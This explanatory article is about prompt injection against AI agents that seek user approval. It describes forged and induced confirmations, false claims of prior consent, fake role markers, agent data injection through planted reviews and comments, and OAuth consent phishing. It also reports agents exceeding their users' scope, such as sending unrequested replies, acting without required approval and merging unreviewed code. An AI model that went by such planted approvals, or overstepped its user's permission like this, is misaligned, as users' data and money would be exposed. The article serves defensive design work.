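# Spoofed and Induced User Confirmations: Prompt Injection Against Agents That Ask Permission

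## How an agent asks for permission, and where the request can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading a mailbox, filling in a web form, running a command or moving money. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so many agents first send their user a confirmation request, which asks the user to allow or refuse the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. According to the paper, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval covers exactly the action that then runs. Many of the approval methods agents use today do not meet both conditions.

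A model takes in text, often with images, and produces text, which changes nothing in the world on its own. To act, the model produces a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient, a subject and an attachment. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, runs that call. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness as a loop that takes the user's input and uses the model to generate tool calls or replies. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a screen, compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. The harness carries out the clicks that the model returns, sends back a new screenshot, and repeats this until the model requests no more actions.

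At each turn of the loop, the model can use only what the harness has put in its context window. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines the window as the maximum number of tokens (the fragments in which a model processes text) that the model can use in one call, input and output together. The harness adds the developer's instructions first, then the user's request, then the result of every tool call, so the text grows as the task proceeds. An email that the agent opens goes into the same window as the user's own words.

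In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the agent plants instructions or false facts in something the agent will read while doing its user's task, such as a web page, a PDF or a calendar invitation. This material is untrusted content, meaning that neither the user nor the developer wrote it. Developers can mark it as data, and training can teach a model to give it less weight. But David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that a mark is only more text for the model to weigh. Programmers can make a database engine treat input strictly as data, but a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far and enforces no boundary between instructions and data within it. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

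Some models are much more susceptible to this attack than others. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models on planted text that presented a dangerous action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models, of the sort companies use for high-volume work, attempted the unauthorized action in 60 per cent of trials, and the 15 flagship models did so in 19 per cent. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. The test ran in a sandbox, and whether an attempt does harm depends on how the harness handles it.

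### Why agents ask at all

A flat ban would be the simplest protection. A developer can write into the harness that the agent never sends email outside the company, and no text in the context window can alter that code. But flat bans are wrong too often, because no developer can list all the exceptions beforehand. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that blocks passport details from going to any website except recognized airlines. The rule blocks a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and it lets airlines receive the details even when a traveller never wants them shared with anybody.

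The rule against sending anything outside the company therefore gets an exception for when the user agrees. The exception covers all the cases that nobody foresaw, and the user only has to answer an occasional question. But it also makes the attacker's job easier. Instead of defeating the harness, as a flat ban would require, the attacker can use anything that passes for the user's agreement, so the ban is only as strong as the evidence that the user agreed.

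Suppose a company uses an assistant to reconcile its supplier invoices. The assistant reads the emailed invoices, matches them against payments and calculates totals for the quarter. The company's outside auditor needs the totals, and the finance clerk who uses the assistant has told it that it may send the auditor summary totals only. The invoices, which contain prices and bank details, must stay inside the company. The assistant must ask the clerk before sending anything else outside. Suppliers write the invoices, so every invoice is untrusted content, and anyone who can email one to the company can put text into the assistant's context window.

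### A confirmation in six steps

An agent's permission request has six steps after the model proposes an action: deciding to ask, describing the action, displaying it, receiving the answer, recording the answer, and executing the action. Each step gets its information from a different source, and an attacker looks for steps whose source an outsider can write to.

*Deciding to ask.* In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or whenever a small function that inspects the call returns true. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the toolkit evaluates this rule each time the tool is about to run. The developer writes the rule, but the model supplies the arguments that the function inspects. In other designs, the model decides when to ask. OpenAI's integration guide for screen-operating agents offers confirmation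 rules that developers can paste into an agent's instructions, and it sorts actions by when the user must consent. The agent should always ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message or confirms a payment. For uploading a file, or logging in to a site that the user named, "pre-approval can be enough" if the user's first prompt explicitly allowed it. The guide adds that developers must also enforce the rules in their own software, because a model's request to act is not permission.

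A model that works from written rules has to judge whether its user has already agreed, and it can get this wrong even without an attacker. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the setting on "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and the log in the browser showed the action tagged as requiring no approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the prompt, though a model's account of its own reasons, unlike the log entry, is poor evidence. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, gave the researchers no way to set permissions and opened Gmail without approval, which the ordinary ChatGPT required for that step.

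*Describing the action.* The user judges a tool call by a description of it, which the model often writes. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that users of coding agents approve a summary written by the same agent whose action is in question. Sometimes the wording comes from the web page instead. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a page whose only button is labeled as saving a draft, although the form behind it transfers money. The user has asked the agent to save a draft, and a confirmation request that takes its wording from the label matches that instruction, so the user unknowingly approves the transfer.

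The application displays the permission request on a screen. OpenAI's toolkit gives the application the tool's name and arguments, and the application's developer decides how to present them. This is the usual arrangement. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, which are toolkits of the same kind, and every one that had structured arguments to show left the display to the developer. Each company's own code therefore determines whether the user can see a second recipient or whether a long list of attachments runs off the edge of the dialog.

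*Receiving the answer.* The answer should come from the user, as a click, a typed word or a tap on a phone. The harness detects only that an answer has arrived on some channel. If the channel is the agent's own chat, anyone who can write in that chat can answer. If the channel is a button on a screen that the agent operates, the agent can press it. Kodathala and colleagues contrast replying "yes" in the chat with answering on a page that a separate gateway serves to the user's phone, where the agent has no access.

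The harness may record the user's decision. If it doesn't, the only record of an approval is a line in the conversation.

*Executing.* The harness runs the tool call with arguments from the model, which should be the same ones the user saw. Weng calls this match between what the user sees, what the user approves and what runs "consent integrity". It can fail even after an accurate dialog if the arguments change while the call is waiting.

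### A yes in the conversation and a yes in the program

How the assistant records the user's answer strongly affects which attacks are possible. Suppose the assistant asks its question in the chat and the clerk types "yes". That word goes into the context window along with forty invoices and the results of every earlier tool call. When it is time to send, the model infers from the window that the clerk has agreed, and no other part of the system checks. If an invoice contains a sentence about what the clerk has agreed to, that sentence is in the window too, and the model has to distinguish it from the clerk's own answer every time.

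OpenAI's toolkit keeps the approval decision out of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, when the model calls a tool that needs approval, the run records an interruption and does not execute the tool. It returns the interruption to the application with a saved state of the run. The application approves or rejects each pending item, then resumes the same run from that state "instead of starting a new user turn". Because the application's code sets the approval as a value attached to the pending call, the call stays pending whatever assurances an invoice contains. OpenAI's current guide to computer use states that text in a page, a document or a tool result cannot grant permission. Software enforces that rule when approval is program state, but when approval is chat text, the rule is another instruction that the model may or may not follow.

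Storing the decision in program state also has limits. The application still has to get the answer from somewhere. OpenAI's sample code prints a question in a terminal and reads the reply, so the stored decision is only as trustworthy as that terminal. The toolkit also lets an application mark a tool as always approved for the rest of the run. This is a standing approval, a permission given once that lets later actions of the same kind run without asking. If the clerk's yes to one email becomes a standing approval, the assistant can write to any address until the run ends. The audit by Kodathala and colleagues also found that the runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags, so an outside party cannot verify them afterwards. Crosley (2026) argues in *AI Agent Approval Prompts Are Not Authorization* that an approval is the event of a person deciding something, while an authorization is a grant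 with a definite scope, and that software can record an approval without that scope ever having been defined.

### Where the attacks enter

A *forged approval* is text or an input event that passes for the user's approval when the user gave none. It enters at the receiving step, and also at the recording step in a chat-based design, where the two steps are hardly distinct. In the invoice case, a passage in a PDF might imitate a reply from the clerk. OpenAI's integration guide warns about a similar attack, in which page elements pose as messages from the user or the system. Storing approvals as program state stops forged text, because a PDF cannot set a flag. It does not stop a forged click, because the application sets the flag whenever it registers a button press, whoever or whatever caused it. Stopping forged clicks requires proof that a person answered.

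*Claimed prior consent* works earlier, at the step where the agent decides whether to ask. Instead of imitating the clerk, the planted text states, as a supplier's covering note might, that the clerk has already cleared the full invoices for the auditor. If the assistant believes this, it has no reason to ask, so no dialog appears and the attacker doesn't need to forge an answer. This attack is hard to rule out because prior consent is real and useful. OpenAI's guidance allows for it, users give it all the time, and honest business correspondence often mentions who has approved what. The benefit of program state here depends on whether the harness or the model decides when to ask. If a rule in the harness holds every message to an outside address, the clerk is asked regardless of the covering note. If the model decides and believes the note, the harness never creates the pending call that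 a missing approval would have blocked.

With an *induced approval*, the harness does ask the clerk, and the clerk does say yes, but the attacker has shaped the request at the describing or displaying step so that it looks harmless and permits more than it appears to. For example, the clerk reads that the assistant wants to send the auditor the quarter's totals, but the attached workbook also contains every invoice line, or the address belongs to someone else. After that, everything works as designed. The clerk's answer is genuine, the record is accurate, and the harness executes the call that was pending, so proving who clicked would not help. The clerk needed a description that the attacker had not influenced and enough attention to read it. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine requests, makes careful reading less likely.

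### The confused deputy

Computer security called the underlying fault the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates users' code, in a system directory and gave it permission to write there so that it could collect statistics in a file. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

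Hardy considers the obvious patches and rejects them. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to keep extending the list. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission. The compiler then ran with both the user's authority and its own, and could not indicate which one a given write relied on. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the destination file. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot send output there.

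A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another, without checking that the authority was meant for that target. The invoice assistant closely fits this description, because its right to send mail comes from the clerk, but a supplier's PDF can influence what it sends and to whom. Mellafe Zuvic looked for the missing check in three widely used toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three control which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether anybody authorized a particular call with particular values. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A gate that compared the account with a list written by the operator blocked the identical call. Without such a gate, the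 model supplies both the action and the fact that is supposed to authorize it. Mellafe Zuvic requires that nothing in the policy derive from model output at any stage.

David C is more pessimistic about the deputy itself. Programmers can repair a compiler like Hardy's, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what it can do once confused. An operator's list does that for anything the operator can specify in advance, such as the auditor's address. It can't include the clerk's answer to a question that hasn't come up yet. That answer has to reach the harness during the task, when the context window is already full of invoices, through a channel that the people who wrote the invoices can't write to.

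## Text that claims the user has already agreed

A language model can't verify who wrote a "yes" in the text it reads. An attacker can therefore avoid the confirmation request by planting text that makes the model act as if the user has already agreed. If the user is a finance clerk, for example, the attacker could plant the clerk's supposed agreement in a supplier's invoice.

### Why a model cannot authenticate a yes

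The application around the model tracks where each message came from. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, the application assigns every message a role, such as developer, user or tool. The model, however, receives the messages as one long sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each message begins and ends. During training it learned to associate one marker with the user's wishes and another with a program's output. That association is usually reliable, but no part of the model enforces it.

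A fake marker can work without being an exact copy. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that models often accept characters that only resemble the real punctuation, including some that ordinary software would reject because it reads punctuation by fixed rules. A developer who strips every exact copy of a marker from a web page may still leave text that a model treats as a marker.

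To authenticate someone is to test for something that only the right person could supply, such as a password or a signature made with a secret key. A "yes" does not authenticate the clerk, because anyone can write it. The clerk's name, tone and recent business don't either, because a supplier may know them too. The model can judge whether a message sounds like the clerk, but another program would have to check that the clerk wrote it and report the result where outsiders cannot write.

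The planted text also doesn't have to contain a command. *SPA* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent follows its user's plan in the intended sequence but takes one value, such as the account for a transfer, from the attacker. A false statement that the user has agreed works in much the same way. The developer's own rule is to ask unless the user has already agreed, so an agent that believes the statement acts without asking.

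### Four kinds of false approval

A *plain claim of prior consent*, like the supplier's covering note about the full invoices, does not hide who wrote it, so the model's only error is accepting the claim as true.

An *imitated user turn* is text made to look like the clerk's own message, such as a quoted reply further down an email thread. Here the model also misidentifies who wrote the text.

A *forged record of an earlier step* is planted text that resembles a tool's output. It leads the model to treat a check as already run, or a request as already answered, when neither has happened.

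In a *misread reply*, the assistant mistakes a real message from the user for permission. Suppose text in an invoice leads the assistant to treat the clerk's next friendly message as permission to send the workbook. The clerk reads the quarter's totals and types "good, thanks", and the assistant sends the workbook. Verifying who wrote the reply would not have helped, because the clerk did write it. The reply had nothing to do with sending the workbook, and the assistant needed a way to match an answer to a specific question.

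### How well claims and invented messages work

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested plain claims on an email assistant. They built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one email of each pair, the clause was a claim of existing authority for the assistant to act, such as an earlier agreement or a company policy. In the other, it was an ordinary request. In some tests, the user had told the assistant to reply to such emails. In others, the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing.

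When the user wanted only a summary, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, still replied to 49.8 per cent of emails that did not assert authority. Falsely asserting authority raised the rate by about four percentage points, to 54.0 per cent. An attacker therefore gained little from the false claim, because the model often went beyond the user's request without it.

When the researchers gave a sample of the same emails to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer Anthropic model, it sent a reply in only 0.67 per cent of cases. They then had another copy of Claude rewrite the emails for 150 scenarios, in three independent runs of up to 15 attempts each, with a judge commenting after every attempt. The rewritten emails succeeded in 96.7 per cent of cases, and the first rewrite was enough in 61.4 per cent.

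The most common strategy was to invent an earlier message from the user. In its written reasoning, Claude attributed the claim of authority in an original email to a third party and flagged a prompt injection, but it described the permission in the rewritten version as something the user had "explicitly stated". The model also cannot check when a message was written, so an invented later permission could override a real earlier restriction. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, in 63.3 per cent of cases on GPT-5.4, 89.3 per cent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro.

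The attacking model could see the assistant's developer instructions and try again after a failure, which a supplier normally could not do. The researchers also counted an attack as successful once the assistant called its email tool. A harness that held every outgoing message for the clerk would have stopped those calls, at least until the clerk answered. The results therefore measure how easily the model can be misled into calling the tool when its own judgment is the only safeguard.

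### Attacks that invent no consent

In a second test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the attacking model to argue from the user's interests, such as the harm that a delay might cause, and not to fabricate quotations or claim prior agreement. The resulting emails rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0 per cent of cases on GPT-5.2. The attacking model did not reliably obey the ban, and some of the successful emails still said that the user had agreed. The researchers therefore treat the test as qualitative, and the 79 per cent is a poor estimate of what persuasion achieves alone. Other successful emails made no such claim. Some, for example, presented the step as a formality or said that all the other department heads had already confirmed.

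In a cleaner test with no attacker, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email contained two requests. The user had authorized one of them but not the other, which was to message an outside contact. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. In these cases, the models extended the permission for one request to the other. A misread reply depends on the same tendency, because the model again applies a real permission to something the user never considered.

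When the user added that outside communication needed sign-off, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude and to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2. In another set of 300 scenarios, models were less likely to carry out a request outside their remit after a run of ordinary requests from the sender than when they had no history with the sender. The rate fell from 29.9 to 7.0 per cent for Claude, from 36.2 to 24.5 per cent for GPT-5.4, and from 32.2 to 24.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

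These findings count against any defence that looks only for false claims of consent. They also give users an easy precaution, stating what the assistant may not do as well as what it may. But this limit is still only text that the model may fail to follow, as the remaining 12 per cent shows.

### Forged records and agent data injection

Work by Choi and colleagues, posted in July 2026, concerns details that an agent accepts without checking. When an email tool returns a message, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the body. Choi and colleagues call the address trusted data and the body untrusted data, which is the only part an attacker can write. In the familiar kind of prompt injection, the model responds almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions, whereas in *agent data injection* it responds almost as if that text were part of the trusted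 data. It continues the user's task, but with false information about who said what or what has already happened.

The researchers demonstrated three attacks on commercial and open-source agents:

- A planted product review made browsing agents press the wrong button on a shopping page, so that an agent asked to summarize reviews bought something. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
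- A comment on a public software project appeared to come from one of the project's maintainers. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which all write and run code, accepted the false author and proposed the attacker's command as the maintainer's fix.
- A proposed code change came with a description that the same three coding agents misread as the record of a finished review. They judged the change safe without looking at the real code and moved to merge it.

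The false review is a forged record of an earlier step. An agent that checks its history for the user's agreement relies on the same kind of record, although Choi and colleagues did not forge a user's approval.

To measure how often models make this mistake, the researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 cases they wrote from material such as emails, calendar entries and web pages. An attack succeeded if the model gave the planted value in its answer. On records in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, success rates ranged from 31.3 to 43.3 per cent. On web pages, they ranged from 33.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100 per cent for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. All six models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

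A further test used complete agents built on GPT-5.2 to carry out simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Conventional injected instructions succeeded in 0.2 per cent of 935 attempts, even with no protection beyond the model's own training. Agent data injection succeeded in 49.1 per cent of 108 attempts. This suggests that training models to resist injected instructions has largely worked, but that agents are still vulnerable to planted facts.

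OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that all three had confirmed the attack as valid, but that the team had not heard of any released or planned fix. The outlet found no public report of anyone using the technique outside research.

### What developers tell their models about relayed approval

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's, then the user's. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this ranking, the Chain of Command, as the core of the Spec. Tool results, quoted text and the assistant's earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranked source delegates it to them.

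OpenAI's rule about scope fits the supplier's note better than the ranking alone, because the note contains no instruction. Under that rule, an agent and its user should share an understanding of what the agent may do, and the agent must stay within it unless "the original user or developer" explicitly approves a change. This applies even when a step outside the scope seems to be in the user's interest. A supplier is neither the user nor the developer, so nothing in an invoice can widen what the clerk allowed. If it is unclear where an instruction came from, the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences.

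When an agent hands work to other agents, OpenAI wants them all to keep to the same scope. It also recommends a structured record of that scope, with fields for permitted tools and maximum cost, so that the platform can check and enforce it. The record matters because, as OpenAI acknowledges, its production models do not yet fully reflect its written guidance.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from other sources of input, such as documents, search results and tool results. Claude should treat instructions from these other sources as information. The same applies to output returned by subagents, which are other copies of Claude working under its direction. If a subagent reports that the user has agreed, the directing copy still has to check whether the user did.

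Messages from a directing agent to its subagents carry more authority than the messages they send back, because the directing agent acts as their principal. If it believes a false claim that the user has consented, it can pass that claim on to them. Ranking messages by source will not expose the error, because the message does come from their principal. An approval that passes through several agents therefore needs a record that each agent can check with the harness.

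Anthropic also asks Claude to be more cautious about text that would loosen a restriction than about text that would tighten one. If part of a user's message is presented as coming from the company running the application, Claude should give it no more than a user's level of trust without some verification, but Claude can be less wary if the text would only make its behaviour safer. The same asymmetry makes sense for consent, because obeying a planted refusal delays the clerk, while obeying a planted permission may send the invoices to a stranger.

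### Ranking sources and marking text

Training a model to give tool results less weight is the most direct way to put such rankings into practice. The 0.2 per cent rate for injected instructions suggests that such training can work very well against orders, but the evidence on claims of consent is less encouraging. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained further to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign replied to 88.2 per cent of the emails that asserted authority and 85.1 per cent of those that didn't, far more than the ordinary Llama model did.

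The researchers suggest that the SecAlign model may have learned to resist text with the surface features of an injection, which these emails lacked. It was also worse at reporting injections. Both models refused to act on 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest, but when asked to report suspicious content, the ordinary model flagged 89.8 per cent of them and the SecAlign model flagged 54.6 per cent. SecAlign is one training method applied to one older model, so other methods may do better. Still, resisting injected commands is evidently a different skill from staying within the limits of a user's permission.

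Filters that screen incoming text have a similar weakness. Meta's two Prompt Guard classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails that asserted authority from their neutral counterparts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Poor results are expected because a false claim of approval and a true one can be the same sentence. Whether the claim is true depends on what the clerk did, and the filter has access only to the email.

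Another approach is marking, in which the developer labels untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) lists two such methods as partial defences. Spotlighting makes the separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data clearer, and StruQ puts them in separate parts of a structured prompt. David C's objection, that a mark is only more text for the model to weigh, applies to any label the model has to interpret. But a label that the attacker cannot predict is harder to imitate than a fixed one.

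OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser resisted the attack with the false button because it gave each page element a random identifier. When Choi and colleagues added random tags to the field names in JSON records, the success rate against individual models fell from 31.3–43.3 per cent to at most 3.0 per cent. On web pages it fell to zero, but attacks that guessed the identifier correctly still succeeded 60 to 100 per cent of the time.

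In complete agents, random tags reduced the success rate of attacks only from 49.1 to 28.7 per cent, while the agents' success rate at ordinary tasks fell from 86.5 to 83.3 per cent. The attacks that still worked typically added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, for example when it totalled a series of transactions, as the invoice assistant does every quarter.

Even perfect source tags would not prevent false claims of consent. A tag can show that the mail service supplied the sender's address and that the supplier wrote the body. If the supplier falsely writes that the clerk has agreed, the tag correctly identifies the supplier as the source, but the model still has to assess whether the claim is true.

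One defence, the strict version of CaMeL, stopped every agent data injection attack in the test. CaMeL tracks where each value came from and restricts how the agent may use it. The strict version also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed to 36.5 per cent. Progent, which checks tool calls against a written policy, kept that share at 81.4 per cent but let 22.2 per cent of attacks through. Neither result makes a persuasive case for protecting every value in every task, but protecting only the user's approval is a much smaller job.

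### Why a claim of consent is no evidence of consent

Text is evidence for a conclusion if it is more likely to appear when the conclusion is true than when it is false. A note from an honest supplier saying that the clerk has approved something is probably evidence of approval, because honest people seldom write such notes without a reason. But an attacker will write the note whether or not the clerk has approved anything. Once the assistant acts on such notes, every competent attacker will include one, so the notes don't help the assistant distinguish attackers from honest senders. The assistant can learn something from the claim only if it already knows that the sender is honest.

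Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a more formal argument, which compares two situations where the agent has exactly the same information. In the first, the user has agreed and the agent should act. In the second, an attacker has faked the user's agreement and the agent should not act. Since the agent cannot tell the situations apart, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore wrongly holds back in the first with probability 1 − *p* and carries out the attack in the second with probability *p*. These error probabilities always add up to one, so a stricter or more trusting policy can reduce one only by increasing the other. A more intelligent model would face the same limit unless it found some information that differed between the two situations.

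The proof does not show that such a pair of situations always exists, because that depends on what the agent can verify. The researchers list several things that could distinguish the two situations, including a cryptographic signature, a check against outside records, and a question to the user. Their pessimistic title is therefore justified mainly for an agent that has to decide alone. An assistant that can ask the clerk can resolve the uncertainty, and a false claim of consent is harmful because it leads the assistant not to ask.

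A good objection to all this is that people do leave real permissions in documents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an emailed request for a travel refund that says the head of department has approved it. If that is true, an assistant that ignores everything in its incoming mail will delay a valid refund. The clerk may also keep standing instructions in a shared file and expect the assistant to follow them. A rule that documents never count as permission would make the assistant tiresome to use, and users would soon look for ways around it.

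A document can point the assistant to evidence of approval without counting as the approval. The supplier's note gives the assistant a reason to ask the clerk a specific question, which the clerk can answer with one tap if the note is true. The company's refund system should have a record of the head of department's approval, which the assistant can look up. The extra check takes a few seconds when a claim is true and is the only thing that prevents the harm when it is false.

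Users can also give a document authority in advance. The clerk could tell the assistant, in her own message, to follow the file of standing instructions. The permission then comes from her, and its safety depends on who can edit the file. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a case in which a user tells the assistant to follow a company wiki page that somebody has altered to include directives weakening account security. Although the user did delegate authority to the page, OpenAI still wants the assistant to ask before making the changes. Delegation to a document works best for routine matters, with a separate question for anything that could have serious or irreversible consequences.

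OpenAI warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial steps could train them to approve everything. This is a reason to ask about fewer actions, and the harness can choose which ones by what they do, such as sending a file outside the company. It should not skip a confirmation because an incoming email says the user has already agreed.

### Keeping the approval out of the conversation

A harness that controls when to request approval and stores the answer as program state blocks the supplier's claim and the imitated reply, as well as the other two kinds of false approval. A forged record has no effect because the harness checks its own list of approvals, not the model's account of what happened. When the clerk types "good, thanks" in the chat, the pending message remains unsent because only an answer to the request for that message can release it.

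In *Takedown*, however, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that three of eight coding agents offered a mode in which the model, rather than the harness, judges whether a command needs approval, and that one used this mode by default.

The attacks by Choi and colleagues also show a gap in this design, because in each case a real person gave the approval but had no good way to see what was wrong. Before Claude in Chrome clicked the false button, it asked only for permission to click an element, without saying which one or why. The coding agents asked before they ran a command or merged a change, and they also showed their reasoning. But that reasoning relied on the false comment or the imaginary review, so it made the step seem sensible and routine.

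Having a second model check the action did not help much. LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's actions with its user's request, let 94 of the 108 attacks through and referred the other 14 to a human. It gave the right reason for only one of those referrals and cited unrelated problems for the other 13, which would send the reviewer to look in the wrong place. A developer could have caught the false review by reading the proposed code change outside the agent, but Choi and colleagues point out that this would defeat the purpose of having an agent do the reviewing.

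## OAuth consent phishing: a genuine screen with a deceptive requester

Induced approvals are older than AI agents. Since at least 2017, attackers have persuaded people to give malicious applications access to their mailboxes and files through the permission screens of Google, Microsoft and other account providers, which security researchers call consent phishing. The providers have developed several countermeasures, some of which would also protect an agent's confirmation requests.

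### How an application gets access

OAuth is a standard that lets an application use part of someone's account without the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs a user's photos from a photo-sharing site. Before OAuth, she would have given the printing service her password, which it would have had to store and could have used to do anything in her account. She could have revoked its access only by changing the password, which would also have locked out every other service that used it.

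In OAuth, a developer first registers an application with the account provider. When a user wants to connect the application, it sends her browser to the provider with a request that identifies the application and lists the requested permissions, called scopes, such as reading mail or seeing contacts. She signs in on the provider's own page, so the application never receives her password. The provider then shows a consent screen with the application's name and the permissions, and she accepts or cancels.

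If she accepts, the provider sends her browser back to the application with an authorization code. The application exchanges the code for an access token, a string that represents particular scopes for a limited time. It sends the token with each request for her data, and the server holding the data checks it. The provider may also issue a refresh token, which the application can use to get new access tokens without asking her again.

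This access can outlast a password change. According to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, a refresh token lasts 90 days by default for most applications, and each use produces a new one, so an active application can keep its access for much longer. If the application runs on a server that can keep a secret, its refresh token still works after the user changes her password. Whether a reset by an administrator revokes the token depends on which Microsoft console the administrator uses. By contrast, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password cancels the tokens of applications that can read a user's mail, except scripts built on Google's Apps Script.

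### A real screen for a malicious application

Suppose the finance clerk receives an email, apparently from a supplier, with a link to view an invoice. The link opens Microsoft's real sign-in page. She signs in and sees a consent screen on which an application called Invoice Viewer requests permission to read her mail. She accepts because she is expecting an invoice. The attacker, who registered the application and chose its name, now has a token for her mailbox.

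Microsoft's guide to investigating these attacks calls the screen an "authentic consent prompt". Because the screen is real, a user who has learned to look for fake sign-in pages will find nothing wrong with the address. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a tap on a phone, doesn't help either, because the clerk completes it herself. Security Risk Advisors' *Defending and Threat Hunting OAuth Consent Phishing* (2026) notes that passkeys, which defeat fake sign-in pages, don't stop this attack.

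The consent screen lists the permissions accurately, but the attacker lies about who made the application and what it is for. Microsoft's incident response team found that 99 per cent of consent phishing attacks used some combination of six groups of permissions, which cover mail, contacts, mailbox settings, the people a user deals with, files and notes. Legitimate applications request the same permissions, so even a careful reader often can't tell from the list whether an application is malicious.

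### Campaigns from 2017 to 2026

An early campaign spread through Gmail in May 2017. According to Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017), victims received what looked like an invitation from one of their contacts to open a Google Doc. The link led to the attacker's application, which requested access to the victim's account, supposedly to open the document. If the victim agreed, the application sent the same message to the victim's contacts. Google stopped the campaign in about an hour and revoked all the access the attacker had gained. Johnson (2017), in *Google provides explanation on recent Google Docs campaign*, quotes the company as saying that the campaign affected fewer than 0.1 per cent of Gmail users, which could still mean almost a million people.

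In 2025, attackers used consent screens as the first stage of a more conventional phishing attack. Proofpoint's *Microsoft OAuth App Impersonation Campaign Leads to MFA Phishing* reports more than 50 impersonated applications, including Adobe and DocuSign. The fake versions typically requested almost harmless permissions, such as viewing a basic profile. Accept and Cancel both led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page that captured the victim's password and signed-in session.

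Proofpoint found that more than two dozen users in over 20 organizations had authorized such applications, but it found evidence of only five account takeovers. Security Risk Advisors says the campaign targeted about 3,000 accounts with a success rate above 50 per cent, but those are Proofpoint's figures for all the activity it linked to Tycoon, a phishing kit that many criminals rent. The fake applications were a small part of that activity.

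Security Risk Advisors describes other attackers who phoned employees, posed as IT support and talked them through authorizing a malicious application in Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. The victims include Google, Cisco and Qantas.

*CoPhish* (Datadog Security Labs, 2025) demonstrated consent phishing through a hosted AI agent. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets customers build chatbots and share them at a Microsoft web address. Datadog's researchers built a chatbot that resembled Microsoft's Copilot, with a login button that led to the consent screen of a malicious application. When a user accepted, the chatbot received the token and forwarded it to the researchers without notifying the user. The attack needed no prompt injection because the researchers controlled the chatbot and had set its login process themselves. TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio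 agents are being hijacked* reports that Microsoft called the technique social engineering and promised to address it.

ConsentFix, an attack from December 2025, avoided the consent screen. The attackers tricked victims into handing over an authorization code issued for Azure CLI, a Microsoft command-line tool. NVISO's *ConsentFix (a.k.a. AuthCodeFix)* (2026) explains that Microsoft approves its own applications in advance for every customer, so users aren't asked for permission when they sign in to one. The attack works even on people who have never used Azure CLI.

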